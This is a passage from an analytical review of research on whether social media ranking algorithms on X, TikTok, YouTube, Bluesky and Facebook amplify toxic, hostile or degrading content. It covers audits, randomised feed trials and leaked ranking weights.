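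Only the left-leaning personas saw an increase in toxic posts. The paper gives no separate baselines for the two groups, but if each persona contributed equally to the overall figures, the share of toxic posts rose from about 3.5% to 6.3% for left-leaning accounts and stayed at a little over 4% for right-leaning ones. Some of the extra toxicity may have been contempt for the left, since the ranked feed showed more right-leaning posts to both groups. The researchers did not record whom the toxic posts attacked, so the data cannot confirm this.

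The agents' behaviour may also have affected the result. They opened the replies to 57% of posts and liked only 6%. Few people open replies that often, and X's ranking system may have counted this as interest in arguments.

Changing the gender suggested by an account's display name had no significant effect when the team pooled all personas. For toxic posts, the estimated effect of a male name on the gap between the two feeds was −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.69 to 0.49). Effects varied between personas, and 26 of 252 separate estimates for age, location and gender were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance would produce. This part of the experiment concerns who sees toxic posts, not whom they target, so men and women could see equal amounts of toxicity even if most of it degraded women.

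### What the figures for X combine

Posts from strangers, which X adds only to the ranked feed, could account for the whole 39.2% increase. For example, if half of the ranked feed came from strangers, 7% of those posts were toxic, and posts from followed accounts stayed at 3.9% toxic, the whole feed would be about 5.4% toxic. That would match the audit's result even though the ranker had not favoured toxic posts from followed accounts.

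An engineer therefore can't use the figure to decide which part of the system to change. The French audit by Bouchaud and colleagues showed that ranking can produce an effect of this size without strangers' posts, but that audit is almost two years older.

The classifier sorted polarizing posts into political, religious, sexual, racial and other conflicts, but the team analysed all the categories together because some were very small. An increase in political quarrels could therefore hide a fall in racist posts, or the reverse. Separate results would help, but they would still not show which group was targeted, because a post that blames Muslims for a country's problems and one that blames Christians would both count as religious.

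### Contentious topics and cooking on TikTok

If engagement ranking favours divisive content, a contentious topic should displace a harmless one in which the user has shown equal interest. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 accounts in the US. The contentious topics were US politics, vaccination, climate change and the claim that the earth is flat, and the harmless topic was cooking.

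Each of the 32 accounts in one group first watched, liked and bookmarked 25 cooking videos and 25 videos that took one side on a contentious topic. It then spent up to an hour a day on TikTok's For You feed for 15 days. A language model, GPT-4.1, picked out videos in the feed that matched these interests. The account watched, liked and bookmarked those videos and skipped the rest after a second or two.

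Videos matching the accounts' interests, mostly cooking, soon made up about 70% of recommendations. Almost none were on the contentious topics, apart from a few on US politics. After three days, the researchers had the accounts watch another 25 contentious videos, but the recommendations hardly changed.

A second group of 32 accounts began with only contentious videos but also liked any cooking videos that came up later. Over 15 days, the eight climate change accounts received 6 videos on their topic, the eight vaccination accounts 126, the eight flat-earth accounts 735 and the eight US politics accounts 5,117. Cooking videos eventually dominated the feeds of all but the politics accounts.

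These results count against the idea that TikTok promotes every divisive subject. They don't show that conflict has no effect on its ranking, because cooking videos may be more plentiful or more popular, and TikTok may hold back topics associated with misinformation. The researchers found that popular hashtags on vaccines and US politics had similar numbers of uses, so a shortage of vaccine videos is unlikely to explain the difference between those two topics.

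The study also did not measure contempt, so a video explaining a bill and a video ridiculing migrants would both count as US politics. However, the political accounts show that TikTok can keep supplying a divisive subject for two weeks to someone who likes it, which would matter if many of the videos were degrading.

An earlier audit came closer to measuring hostility. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports 323 experiments in three states, in which test accounts viewed about 394,000 videos. Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. The imbalance came mainly from videos criticising the other party, and differences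 in likes, views, shares and comments did not explain it.

In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues found the opposite tilt. Four accounts that had liked equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing videos received mostly left-wing ones. A permanent political bias at TikTok would not explain both results. In both periods, the favoured side did not hold the White House, so TikTok may have been promoting attacks on whoever was in power, though two observations are too few to establish that.

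### Who watches extreme channels on YouTube

Researchers have argued longest about YouTube, where most early studies pointed to the recommender as a cause. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) examined seven studies of whether YouTube's recommendations led people to extremist content, and six implicated the recommender. Later work has given more support to the explanation that viewers look for such videos themselves.

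In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record the videos that 1,181 US adults watched between July and December 2020 and the recommendations YouTube showed beside those videos. They used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, such as those of men's rights activists and other critics of social justice movements.

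Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched any from an extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. About 15% of views of extremist channels came from people who subscribed to none of them, compared with 38% for mainstream news channels.

People also reached many of these videos from pages outside YouTube, but the difference from mainstream news was smaller. The share was 52% for alternative videos and 47% for extremist ones, compared with 42% for mainstream news videos.

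The strongest evidence that demand comes from viewers is about their attitudes to women. Most participants had answered questions about hostile sexism in 2018, two years before the researchers recorded their viewing. The statistical model predicts that a typical person with the lowest sexism score would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week, and one with the highest score for 383 minutes. Coldness toward Jews, by contrast, did not predict time spent on any type of channel.

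The study counted a visit as a "rabbit hole" if the viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, the video came from a more extreme type of channel than the previous video, and the viewer did not subscribe to that channel or any other of its type. Only 1 in 10,000 video visits qualified, and these came from 3% of participants.

This strict definition measures how often YouTube recruits new viewers and leaves out how much it shows existing ones. When someone watched an alternative video, 48% of the recommendations beside it led to other alternative videos. A woman whom such a video degrades has little reason to care whether the people laughing at her are new viewers or subscribers.

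*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* notes that recommendations may have introduced people to the channels they later subscribed to. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may likewise have become more sexist after watching recommended videos before 2018.

### Bots that copy real viewers

A panel study cannot show what someone would have watched without making their own choices. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to find out. It worked as follows:

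1. The researchers took a sequence of 120 videos from a real person's viewing history.
2. Four logged-in bots watched the first 60, which gave YouTube the same information about each bot.
3. One bot, the control, continued with the 60 videos that the person had actually watched next.
4. The other three followed fixed rules for 60 videos. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the first 30 in the sidebar, and another picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
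5. The researchers compared how partisan the bots' videos were:

Viewer's preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of a rule-following bot's videos

For someone who watches right-wing videos, a positive result means the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have supplied, while a negative result would mean the recommender was pulling the person further right.

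The team used 125 histories, 93 of them from a group that watched a lot of far-right content. The gap between users' own choices and the bots' videos was positive under all three rules and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. For centrist viewers, there was hardly any gap. Partisanship scores had a standard deviation of 0.08, and "far right" meant a score of 0.16 or more. For someone whose first 60 videos were half far-right and half centrist, the published model implies a gap of roughly 0.09 between their own choices and the top sidebar videos, which is enough to move from the edge of the far-right category to the centre.

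In a second experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist person's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

This is good evidence that, in early 2023, YouTube was not steering committed partisans toward more extreme channels. But the control bot's history came from someone who had already been using YouTube, so what the researchers call preference may include the effect of earlier recommendations. The study also scored whole channels for partisanship and did not measure contempt, so a sober lecture on a far-right channel would score as more extreme than a video mocking disabled people on a centrist channel.

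The bots' results are compatible with a larger audit that found some drift. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 test accounts on political videos and had them follow YouTube's "up next" recommendations. The videos became only slightly more extreme. On a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), the average for the most right-wing accounts rose from 0.77 to 0.79.

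However, the share of recommendations from channels that researchers had listed as "problematic" rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the accounts encountered at least one. Those low rates are enough to explain the 36.1%, since a 2% chance at each of 20 steps would expose about a third of accounts. The lists include white nationalist and men's rights channels, but also socialist and religious conservative ones, so the increase doesn't measure contempt. A recommender could offer heavy partisans milder videos than they would choose themselves and still show some people channels they would never have looked for.

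### Whether creators lead or follow

Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, tested whether creators mostly respond to demand, as they should if viewers' tastes explain everything. They used a year of viewing histories from US adults surveyed in August 2021 and August 2022, comparing 52 people who had become more willing to support illegal or violent action for a cause with 286 whose views had stayed about the same.

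The 52 watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance than the other group's videos, but 5.8% less language about out-groups. The channels they favoured had 39.8% more anger than those the other group favoured. Changes in what creators posted mostly came before changes in what people watched. Among the people who had become more extreme, anger in what creators posted and anger in what people watched seemed to influence each other.

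This complicates the viewer-demand explanation but does not refute it. Creators will always lead viewers to some extent, because nobody can watch a video before someone posts it. The group of interest is also small, and a count of angry words cannot be used to distinguish a rant about taxes from an attack on migrants.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Morosini and colleagues compared a ranked feed with posts from followed accounts, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with a person's own choices. For someone who seeks out far-right videos, a recommender can show fewer of them than that person would choose and still show more hostility than a chronological feed would.

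The platforms may also reward different behaviour. X's score gives points for predicted replies, and insults attract replies. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) found that watching a video seems to matter most on TikTok. A recipe can hold someone's attention as well as an insult can, but it is less likely to start an argument. This would explain why cooking did so well on TikTok, though no study has tested this by running the same accounts on both platforms.

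Video length is a less convincing explanation. In *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms for YouTube*, Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) used logged-out browsers with no viewing history and started from videos about the South China Sea dispute. Recommendations moved toward popular, less varied content sooner for short videos than for long ones. But popular content need not be hostile, and *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) found that recommendations quickly moved from political subjects to cheerful entertainment. The Dublin test accounts received a great deal of misogynistic content on YouTube Shorts after liking such content, so the user's behaviour seems to matter more than the format.

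The panel and bot studies of YouTube came after the company changed its recommendations in 2019 to show less borderline content, so they cannot establish whether the early critics were right about the older system.

Audit results can go out of date quickly, even on one platform. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier TikTok audits. One of those audits, done more than three years before, had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but the new tests found that watching videos did. Following did not seem to work on TikTok's website, and choosing a different metric could reverse a conclusion. No one has similarly retested the 39.2% increase in toxic posts on X, which was measured in the weeks after an election, more than a year before the company published a new ranking system in January 2026.

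## Randomised trials that replace the whole ranking rule

An audit of X or TikTok cannot isolate the engagement objective because it measures everything the company has built, including its filters and its limits on frequent posters. A randomised trial can come closer by assigning users to different ranking rules and comparing what they see, believe and do. In most of these trials, one of the feeds is the company's own, but in a trial published in 2026 the researchers wrote all the rankers themselves.

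### Three feeds on Bluesky

Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) describe that trial in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They ran it on Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter that lets outsiders build feeds. They recruited 2,000 active US users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly gave each person one of three feeds for eight weeks, starting five or six weeks before the November 2024 presidential election. Participants had to log in twice a day, answer a weekly survey, and like, share or write a post at least three times a week.

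The engagement feed started with the posts that got the most engagement on Bluesky over the past day and week. The software then narrowed these to the posts most similar to ones the participant had engaged with before, and ranked them by how likely the participant was to engage. This is simpler than X's ranker, and the published description does not mention giving replies more weight than likes.

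The chronological feed put the newest posts first. It drew on posts from across Bluesky, not only from followed accounts as X's did, so its mix of posts was close to the platform's average.

The researchers called the third feed "diversified extremity". It started from the same posts as the engagement feed but changed the order of the political ones. It lowered posts that were probably toxic and posts by "superposters" (accounts that post more than five times in 24 hours), and raised posts that were probably constructive. It ranked non-political posts by engagement alone.

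A pilot version of this redesigned feed used the following formula, in which P is a probability estimated by Google's Perspective classifier:

Score = ln(likes) × [0.965 × P(toxic) + 1.02 × P(constructive)] ÷ [P(toxic) + P(constructive)]

The fraction acts as a multiplier between 0.965 and 1.02. One of the team's example posts, which called a journalist a liar in obscene terms, had a 0.823 probability of being toxic and a 0.146 probability of being constructive, giving a multiplier of 0.973. A post arguing for less inequality had probabilities of 0.015 and 0.743, giving 1.019. If the insult had 1,000 likes, the other post would need about 730 to rank equally. The penalty was therefore mild, and a popular enough insult could still reach the top. The formula for the live trial added a penalty for superposters, but the supplement gives no values for its weights.

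### What the feeds contained

The engagement feed showed more hostile material than the chronological one. The largest increases were in moral outrage and political content, which were roughly 37% more common before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the 80% figure may apply only to outrage. If a quarter of posts in the chronological feed were political, a 57.3% increase would raise the share to about 39%.

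This result is stronger evidence than any audit provides for the third premise, that ranking shows people more degrading posts than a baseline would. The engagement ranker contained no instruction about hostility, no owner had adjusted it to favour anyone, and all three feeds used the same filters. So the increase must have come from selecting popular posts and matching them to each participant's past behaviour.

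Popularity seems to have mattered more for toxicity than matching. The toxic share peaked at 15.8% among posts chosen for their popularity outside the participant's network, compared with 10.0% among posts from accounts the participant followed. The gap persisted throughout the study, which is consistent with strangers' posts accounting for much of the extra toxicity that Morosini and colleagues found on X.

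However, the outcomes are only loosely related to humiliation. Moral outrage includes anger on behalf of a target. One post in the study criticised Florida officials over the relocation of migrants and called it disturbing to treat people "like logistical problems". The team also counted "intergroup" posts, which mention social groups. Its examples include a post sneering at Trump voters for "lacking cognitive sophistication" and another defending undocumented residents as taxpayers. The first classifier for this category agreed with human coders only 62% of the time, so the researchers replaced it with one that reached 80%.

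The researchers also removed hate speech before any ranking, partly by blocking accounts that repeatedly posted it. This was a reasonable way to protect participants, but it means the trial cannot show whether engagement ranking promotes open contempt for Jews or migrants. Bluesky's users lean left, so much of the partisan hostility participants saw was probably aimed at conservatives.

Bluesky grew rapidly during the trial. Daily posts, likes and follows rose more than tenfold between August and December 2024, and accounts that had joined since September expressed slightly more outrage than older ones. All three feeds drew on the same platform, so the newcomers alone would not create a gap between the feeds, but they may have given the engagement ranker more outrage to promote.

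### What the redesigned feed changed

Compared with the engagement feed, the redesigned feed showed fewer toxic posts and less moral outrage, both before and after the election. The ranker penalised toxic political posts directly, so a fall in toxicity was to be expected, although Kellogg Insight describes the changes as a side effect of giving extreme users less weight, with no instruction to moderate content. In the published peer-review file, a referee made a similar objection, calling the measurement of feed content "almost like a manipulation check". The researchers replied that earlier studies had measured only narrower categories, such as anger and toxicity, and that nobody had shown that engagement ranking amplifies moral and group-related content in general. This reply answers the objection for the engagement feed but not for the redesigned feed.

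Referees also disputed the redesigned feed's original name, "representative diversification", because the feed did not try to match the platform's mix of topics or political views, so the researchers renamed it.

The redesigned feed showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, although its formula promoted them. When a referee asked why, the researchers found two likely reasons. About 10% of the posts that Perspective rated as constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed promoted. Superposters wrote more reasoned political commentary than other users, as well as more toxic posts, so demoting them reduced both. A platform that adopted this design would therefore demote some of its most prolific serious commentators along with the abusive ones.

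### What participants believed and did

Compared with people on the chronological feed, people on the engagement feed thought their own network was more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election. The effects on how they judged toxic posts were more surprising. The table gives the differences in points, with an asterisk marking results significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Engagement minus chronological, before election | After | Redesigned minus engagement, before election | After |
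|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of toxic posts on Bluesky (0 to 100) | −3.75* | −1.28 | +1.52 | +0.76 |
| How acceptable others find toxic political posts (−50 to 50) | −5.19* | −4.78* | +3.42* | +3.13 |
| How acceptable the participant finds them (−50 to 50) | −4.15* | −4.05* | +3.93* | +3.66* |
| Logins per week | −0.76 | +0.63 | +0.17 | −0.54 |

People who saw more toxic posts thought such posts were less acceptable throughout the study and, before the election, less common. The researchers had expected the opposite. Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often attract visible objections, which lead readers to conclude that their network disapproves. If so, promoting abuse may strengthen norms against it among some viewers, though it also exposes more people to the abuse.

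Errors in perceived norms differed little in size between the feeds, although Northwestern University describes the effect as a loss of accuracy. In a model that adjusts for logins, people on the chronological feed overestimated others' acceptance of toxic posts by about 2 points before the election, while people on the engagement feed underestimated it by about 3. Both groups greatly overestimated how common toxic posts were, by about 33 points on the chronological feed and 29 on the engagement feed, so the engagement group was more accurate on this question.

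The feeds had no significant effect on whether participants liked, shared, commented on or wrote hostile posts. Such behaviour was rare in all three groups, which made changes difficult to detect. In an analysis requested by a referee, the team could rule out only falls of more than about 50% to 70% and increases of more than about 100% to 175% for most kinds of content. A feed that made people 50% more likely to engage with moralised attacks could therefore have gone unnoticed. In secondary models, participants' engagement with toxic posts was 1.56 percentage points lower on the engagement feed than on the chronological feed, and their engagement with intergroup posts was slightly higher.

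After the election, people on the redesigned feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed. Logins did not differ between the groups, which the researchers take as a sign that a platform can reduce divisive content without losing activity. This is weak evidence, because the study required everyone to log in twice a day. Time spent would have been a better measure, but when a referee asked for both, the team reported only logins.

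The trial was also too small to settle whether feeds change people's own hostility toward the other party. A referee pointed out at the planning stage that an earlier study had needed 17,635 participants to find effects of 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, and the researchers then stopped treating this hostility as a main outcome. In an exploratory analysis, the feeds had no detectable effect on how extreme participants' views were on six political issues, including abortion and immigration.

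Other objections concerned who stayed in the study and how many tests the researchers ran. Of the 1,834 people who opened their assigned feed, 1,475 completed enough of the study to be included. The team had planned to exclude anyone who missed more than a quarter of the study, but raised the limit to three weeks out of eight with the editor's approval. Dropout was 21.8% on the chronological feed, 19.7% on the engagement feed and 17.2% on the redesigned one. These differences could easily be due to chance, and the main conclusions held under looser exclusion rules.

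The objection about multiple tests is harder to dismiss. The researchers did not correct their preregistered tests for the number they ran, arguing that they were looking for consistent patterns rather than single significant results. The rise in content on the engagement feed is such a pattern, since it appears across several categories. The redesigned feed's effect on perceived acceptability before the election is less secure, because its p-value of 0.027 might not remain significant after a correction.

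### Rate and volume on Twitter

A ranker can expose people to more abuse either by making abuse a larger share of the feed or by getting people to read more. *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) measured both effects for content such as insults and targeted cursing that broke none of Twitter's rules, using data on the tweets people saw during November 2021. The study compared users with ranked timelines to users whom Twitter had randomly assigned to chronological ones. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* made the same kind of comparison, with a control group that included nearly two million daily active accounts.

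Abusive tweets made up a slightly smaller share of what people saw on the ranked timeline. But people with ranked timelines tended to see more tweets, so they saw more abusive ones in total:

Abusive posts seen = abusive share × total posts seen

Suppose 2% of posts in a chronological feed are abusive. Someone who reads 200 posts a day sees 4 abusive ones. If ranking cuts the share to 1.9% but gets that person to read 300 posts, they see 5.7. In this example, ranking increases the number of abusive posts a person sees if it raises the number of posts they read by more than about 5%.

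An engineer judging the ranking rule would use the share of abusive tweets, because it shows what the rule favours. For the people a post degrades, the total matters more, because it is the number of times someone sees the insult. By that measure, Twitter's ranking made things worse, even though abusive tweets made up a slightly smaller share of the ranked timeline than of a chronological one.

Exposure also varied widely between users, which the averages don't show. The most active users saw more abusive tweets, and these made up a larger share of the tweets they saw, so a feature that turns occasional users into heavy ones could increase both the number and the share.

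The lower share contradicts the audits from early 2023, in which Twitter's ranked feed contained more toxic and hostile tweets than its chronological one. The filter described earlier may explain this, since it kept strangers' tweets with high marginal-abuse scores out of recommendations. That would reduce abuse in part of the ranked timeline without changing the chronological one. Twitter also changed owner and altered its system between the studies, which measured different things. If the filter is the explanation, ranking for engagement need not raise the share of abuse when a platform screens the tweets before ranking them.

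### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Another trial took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues, who worked with Meta, randomly assigned consenting users to either a chronological feed or the usual ranked feed for three months.

On Facebook, uncivil posts and posts containing slurs made up a smaller share of the chronological feed than of the ranked feed. Political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources made up a larger share on both platforms. People with the chronological feed also spent much less time on both.

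Uncivil posts made up a smaller share of what Facebook users saw, and users also spent less time there, so they almost certainly saw fewer uncivil posts in total. The change in the total number of political and untrustworthy posts is less clear. If someone reads a fifth fewer posts, the share that is untrustworthy must rise by a quarter for that person to see as many untrustworthy posts as before.

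Uncivil and untrustworthy content can both degrade a group. A slur against migrants would count as uncivil, while a calmly written false story about migrants spreading disease would more likely count as untrustworthy. A chronological feed could therefore reduce open abuse but increase the share of falsehoods that make a group look contemptible. Guess and colleagues did not measure humiliation or separate posts by target, so their results cannot show which change was larger for any particular group.

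The chronological feeds had no detectable effect on affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge. Three months may be too short to change attitudes formed over years. The trial also changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users. Participants' friends kept their ranked feeds, so authors still had the same reasons to write provocative posts. If Facebook had switched everyone at once, authors might have adapted, and no trial that assigns individual users to feeds can measure that. The Bluesky trial has the same limitation.

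### Why switching back may not undo the effects

Gauthier and colleagues compared X's ranked and chronological feeds in a trial published in *Nature* in 2026. They studied political opinions and the political leaning of posts rather than hostility, so their results bear on humiliation content only indirectly. Moving people onto the ranked feed changed some of their political views, but moving people off it did not produce the opposite change. Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026) reports that users changed their views of events and of which issues mattered most, but not their party identification.

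The researchers traced part of this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they returned to the chronological feed. The same could happen with accounts that ridicule women or migrants, so switching to a chronological feed late may achieve less than never having had a ranked one.

### What a chronological feed achieves and costs

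A chronological feed does not reliably lower the share of hostile posts. It lowered the share on Facebook in 2020 and on Bluesky in 2024, but on Twitter in 2021 the share of abusive tweets was slightly higher. The total number of hostile posts people see on a platform is more likely to fall, because they tend to spend less time there, but some will spend that time elsewhere. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, participants spent more time on other sites where nothing was hidden, and people who find a chronological feed dull may do the same.

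For targets, the main benefit of a conventional chronological feed is that fewer strangers see a mocking post. The feed shows the post to the author's followers and to the followers of anyone who shares it, but the platform does not look for other people who might enjoy it.

The news people see may get worse in a chronological feed. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, a late-2023 experiment in which X users spent a week on each feed, found more news in the chronological feed, but from more extreme and slightly less reliable sources. Guess and colleagues found a similar decline in reliability on Facebook and Instagram. Users also lose recommendations they might value, such as a good post from a stranger or a close friend's news from earlier in the day.

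Chronological feeds reduce the time users spend on the platform, and therefore its advertising revenue, so companies have a reason to offer them as an option rather than the default. An option protects targets only if the people who would otherwise see and spread the mockery choose it, and someone who enjoys seeing a group ridiculed has little reason to switch. Demoting hostile posts while leaving the rest of the ranking in place might reduce revenue less, and other trials have tested that approach.

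If a platform moved everyone to chronological order, authors would gain less from provoking people and more from posting often. On Bluesky, superposters wrote more toxic posts and more constructive posts than other users. A limit on how many posts one account can place in a feed would reduce the advantage of posting often, but the feed would no longer be strictly chronological.

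## What happened when platforms changed their weights and rules

Unlike trials on individual users, platform-wide changes can show how authors adapt, because politicians, publishers and ordinary users all face the new ranking at once. But outsiders rarely have a comparison group or figures from before the change. Most of what they know comes from leaked documents or company statements.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

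In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation of internal documents, found that the company was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, which staff feared might eventually lead users to leave.

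Facebook used a points system to measure whether the change was working. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers to the points based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

A post that started an argument could earn far more points than one that people simply liked. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If Facebook had counted all of those comments as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before any multiplier.

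BuzzFeed had its own reason to complain, because its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts toward outrage. Many of the users they surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse.

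Reports from political parties are the most valuable evidence because a trial on individual users could not have produced them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. These reports support the idea that authors adapt to what a ranker rewards, but parties that attack their opponents have an interest in blaming the algorithm. Negative posts may also criticise something like a budget rather than a group of people, and none of these reports concerns posts about minorities.

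Figures from outside the company are harder to interpret. Hagey and Horwitz cite research by the digital risk firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. The ranking change fell within that period, but so did a constitutional crisis that could also explain the rise. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report which found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns. These topics are divisive, but articles about them don't necessarily degrade anyone.

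In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a Facebook spokesperson denied that the ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, saying these had been growing for decades. That is true of partisan divisions in the US, but the change could still have made hostile posts more common in people's feeds.

The company reversed part of the change. Its ranker included a term, which staff called "downstream MSI", that promoted posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. Early tests showed that giving this term less weight for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the fix to other topics if it materially reduced the company's measure of interactions. The term matters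 for humiliating content because reshares carry a mocking post from the author's friends to strangers, but the tests that Hagey and Horwitz describe measured the spread of false content, not contemptuous content.

### The angry reaction

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses the same leaked documents to trace how Facebook changed the weights of its emoji reactions. The table gives each weight as a multiple of a like.

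| Period | Angry | Love, sad | Haha, wow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | no further change reported |

The documents don't show that engineers set out to promote anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the article's framing on this point, noting that the engineers had to give five new signals some weight. But in 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and on toxic posts about politics. Managers rejected proposals to reduce the weight of angry reactions that year, partly because they were reluctant to treat one emotion differently from another.

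After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. This is one of the few cases in which a company lowered the weight of a single action and recorded the results. Outsiders have not been able to check them, and the published accounts don't say how large the reductions were. Facebook also adjusted other signals at about the same time, so the change to the angry reaction may not account for the whole improvement. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each.

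Activity held up, which is not surprising because users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week in 2020, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have been worth only about 2.1 billion points, or 3% of the points from likes. Removing those points would hardly have affected the ranking of most posts, but could have sharply lowered the few that made many people angry. This result doesn't show that Facebook could have removed the points for comments without losing activity, because that would have been a much bigger change.

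Of Facebook's reactions, "haha" best fits ridicule. In 2019 Facebook's staff found that "haha", like "angry", was more common on toxic content, and Rathje and colleagues found that posts with words about political opponents got far more "haha" reactions. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook first cut the weight of "haha" in 2020, but they report no later cut. If there was no later cut, a post that invited people to laugh at migrants kept some of the points it earned from "haha" reactions, while a migrant's account of being abused lost any points it had earned from "angry" reactions.

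Facebook had a separate system for demoting posts, which means moving them lower in the feed without removing them. If software classified a post as harmful, Facebook could halve its score. This would push an average post, which scored a few hundred, well down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Demotion failed on those posts because half a billion was still enough for the top position.

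### X's boost for friends' posts

On 13 July 2026, X announced "a small tweak" to show people's posts more often to their mutuals (users who follow each other). Nikita Bier, then head of product, said the ranker had lacked information about mutuals, which made replies feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize", according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026).

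Bier made a much stronger claim in August. According to 404 Media, he blamed the reply predictor for ragebait and said that X had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude by giving the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post".

The published weights don't match the "15x". According to *X published the real rules of reach*, the August code gives a predicted reply 5 points and adds 15 if the viewer and the author follow each other. That makes 20, or four times the usual weight, while a fifteenfold boost would have made it 75. Bier may have confused adding 15 with multiplying by 15, or the setting X used in July may have differed from the one it published.

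The difference would matter in the earlier worked example, where a viewer might see either a neighbour's photo of a street party or a post mocking migrants.

| Reply weight for mutuals | Neighbour's photo, if mutuals | Mocking post, not from a mutual | Mocking post, if from a mutual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (no boost) | 0.058 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| 20 (published) | 0.133 | 0.190 | 0.790 |
| 75 (a true fifteenfold boost) | 0.408 | 0.190 | 2.990 |

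The photo still ranks below the mocking post with the published weight. A true fifteenfold boost would move the photo well above the mocking post, unless that post also came from a mutual.

As the last column shows, the boost lifts everything friends post, including mockery likely to attract replies. It doesn't lower the scores of strangers' posts, which move down only if the viewer has enough mutuals whose posts can take their place, so someone who mostly follows celebrities and news outlets would notice little difference. The change could therefore reduce quarrels between strangers while helping contempt spread within groups of friends.

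An order of magnitude means a fall of roughly 90%. Bier did not define ragebait, explain how X measured it or publish any figures, and no outside team appears to have compared X's feeds from before and after 13 July. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that the data behind the feed are unclear, so the published code cannot confirm or refute the claim either. Researchers could have tested it with volunteers or test accounts that were already recording X's feed in early July, but they can no longer collect data from before the change.

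### Which groups received the worst hate speech

The changes to weights treated all groups alike, and the reports on them don't specify whom the harmful posts attacked. Facebook's internal research on hate speech examined whom posts attacked, but it covered what the company removed rather than what it ranked highly.

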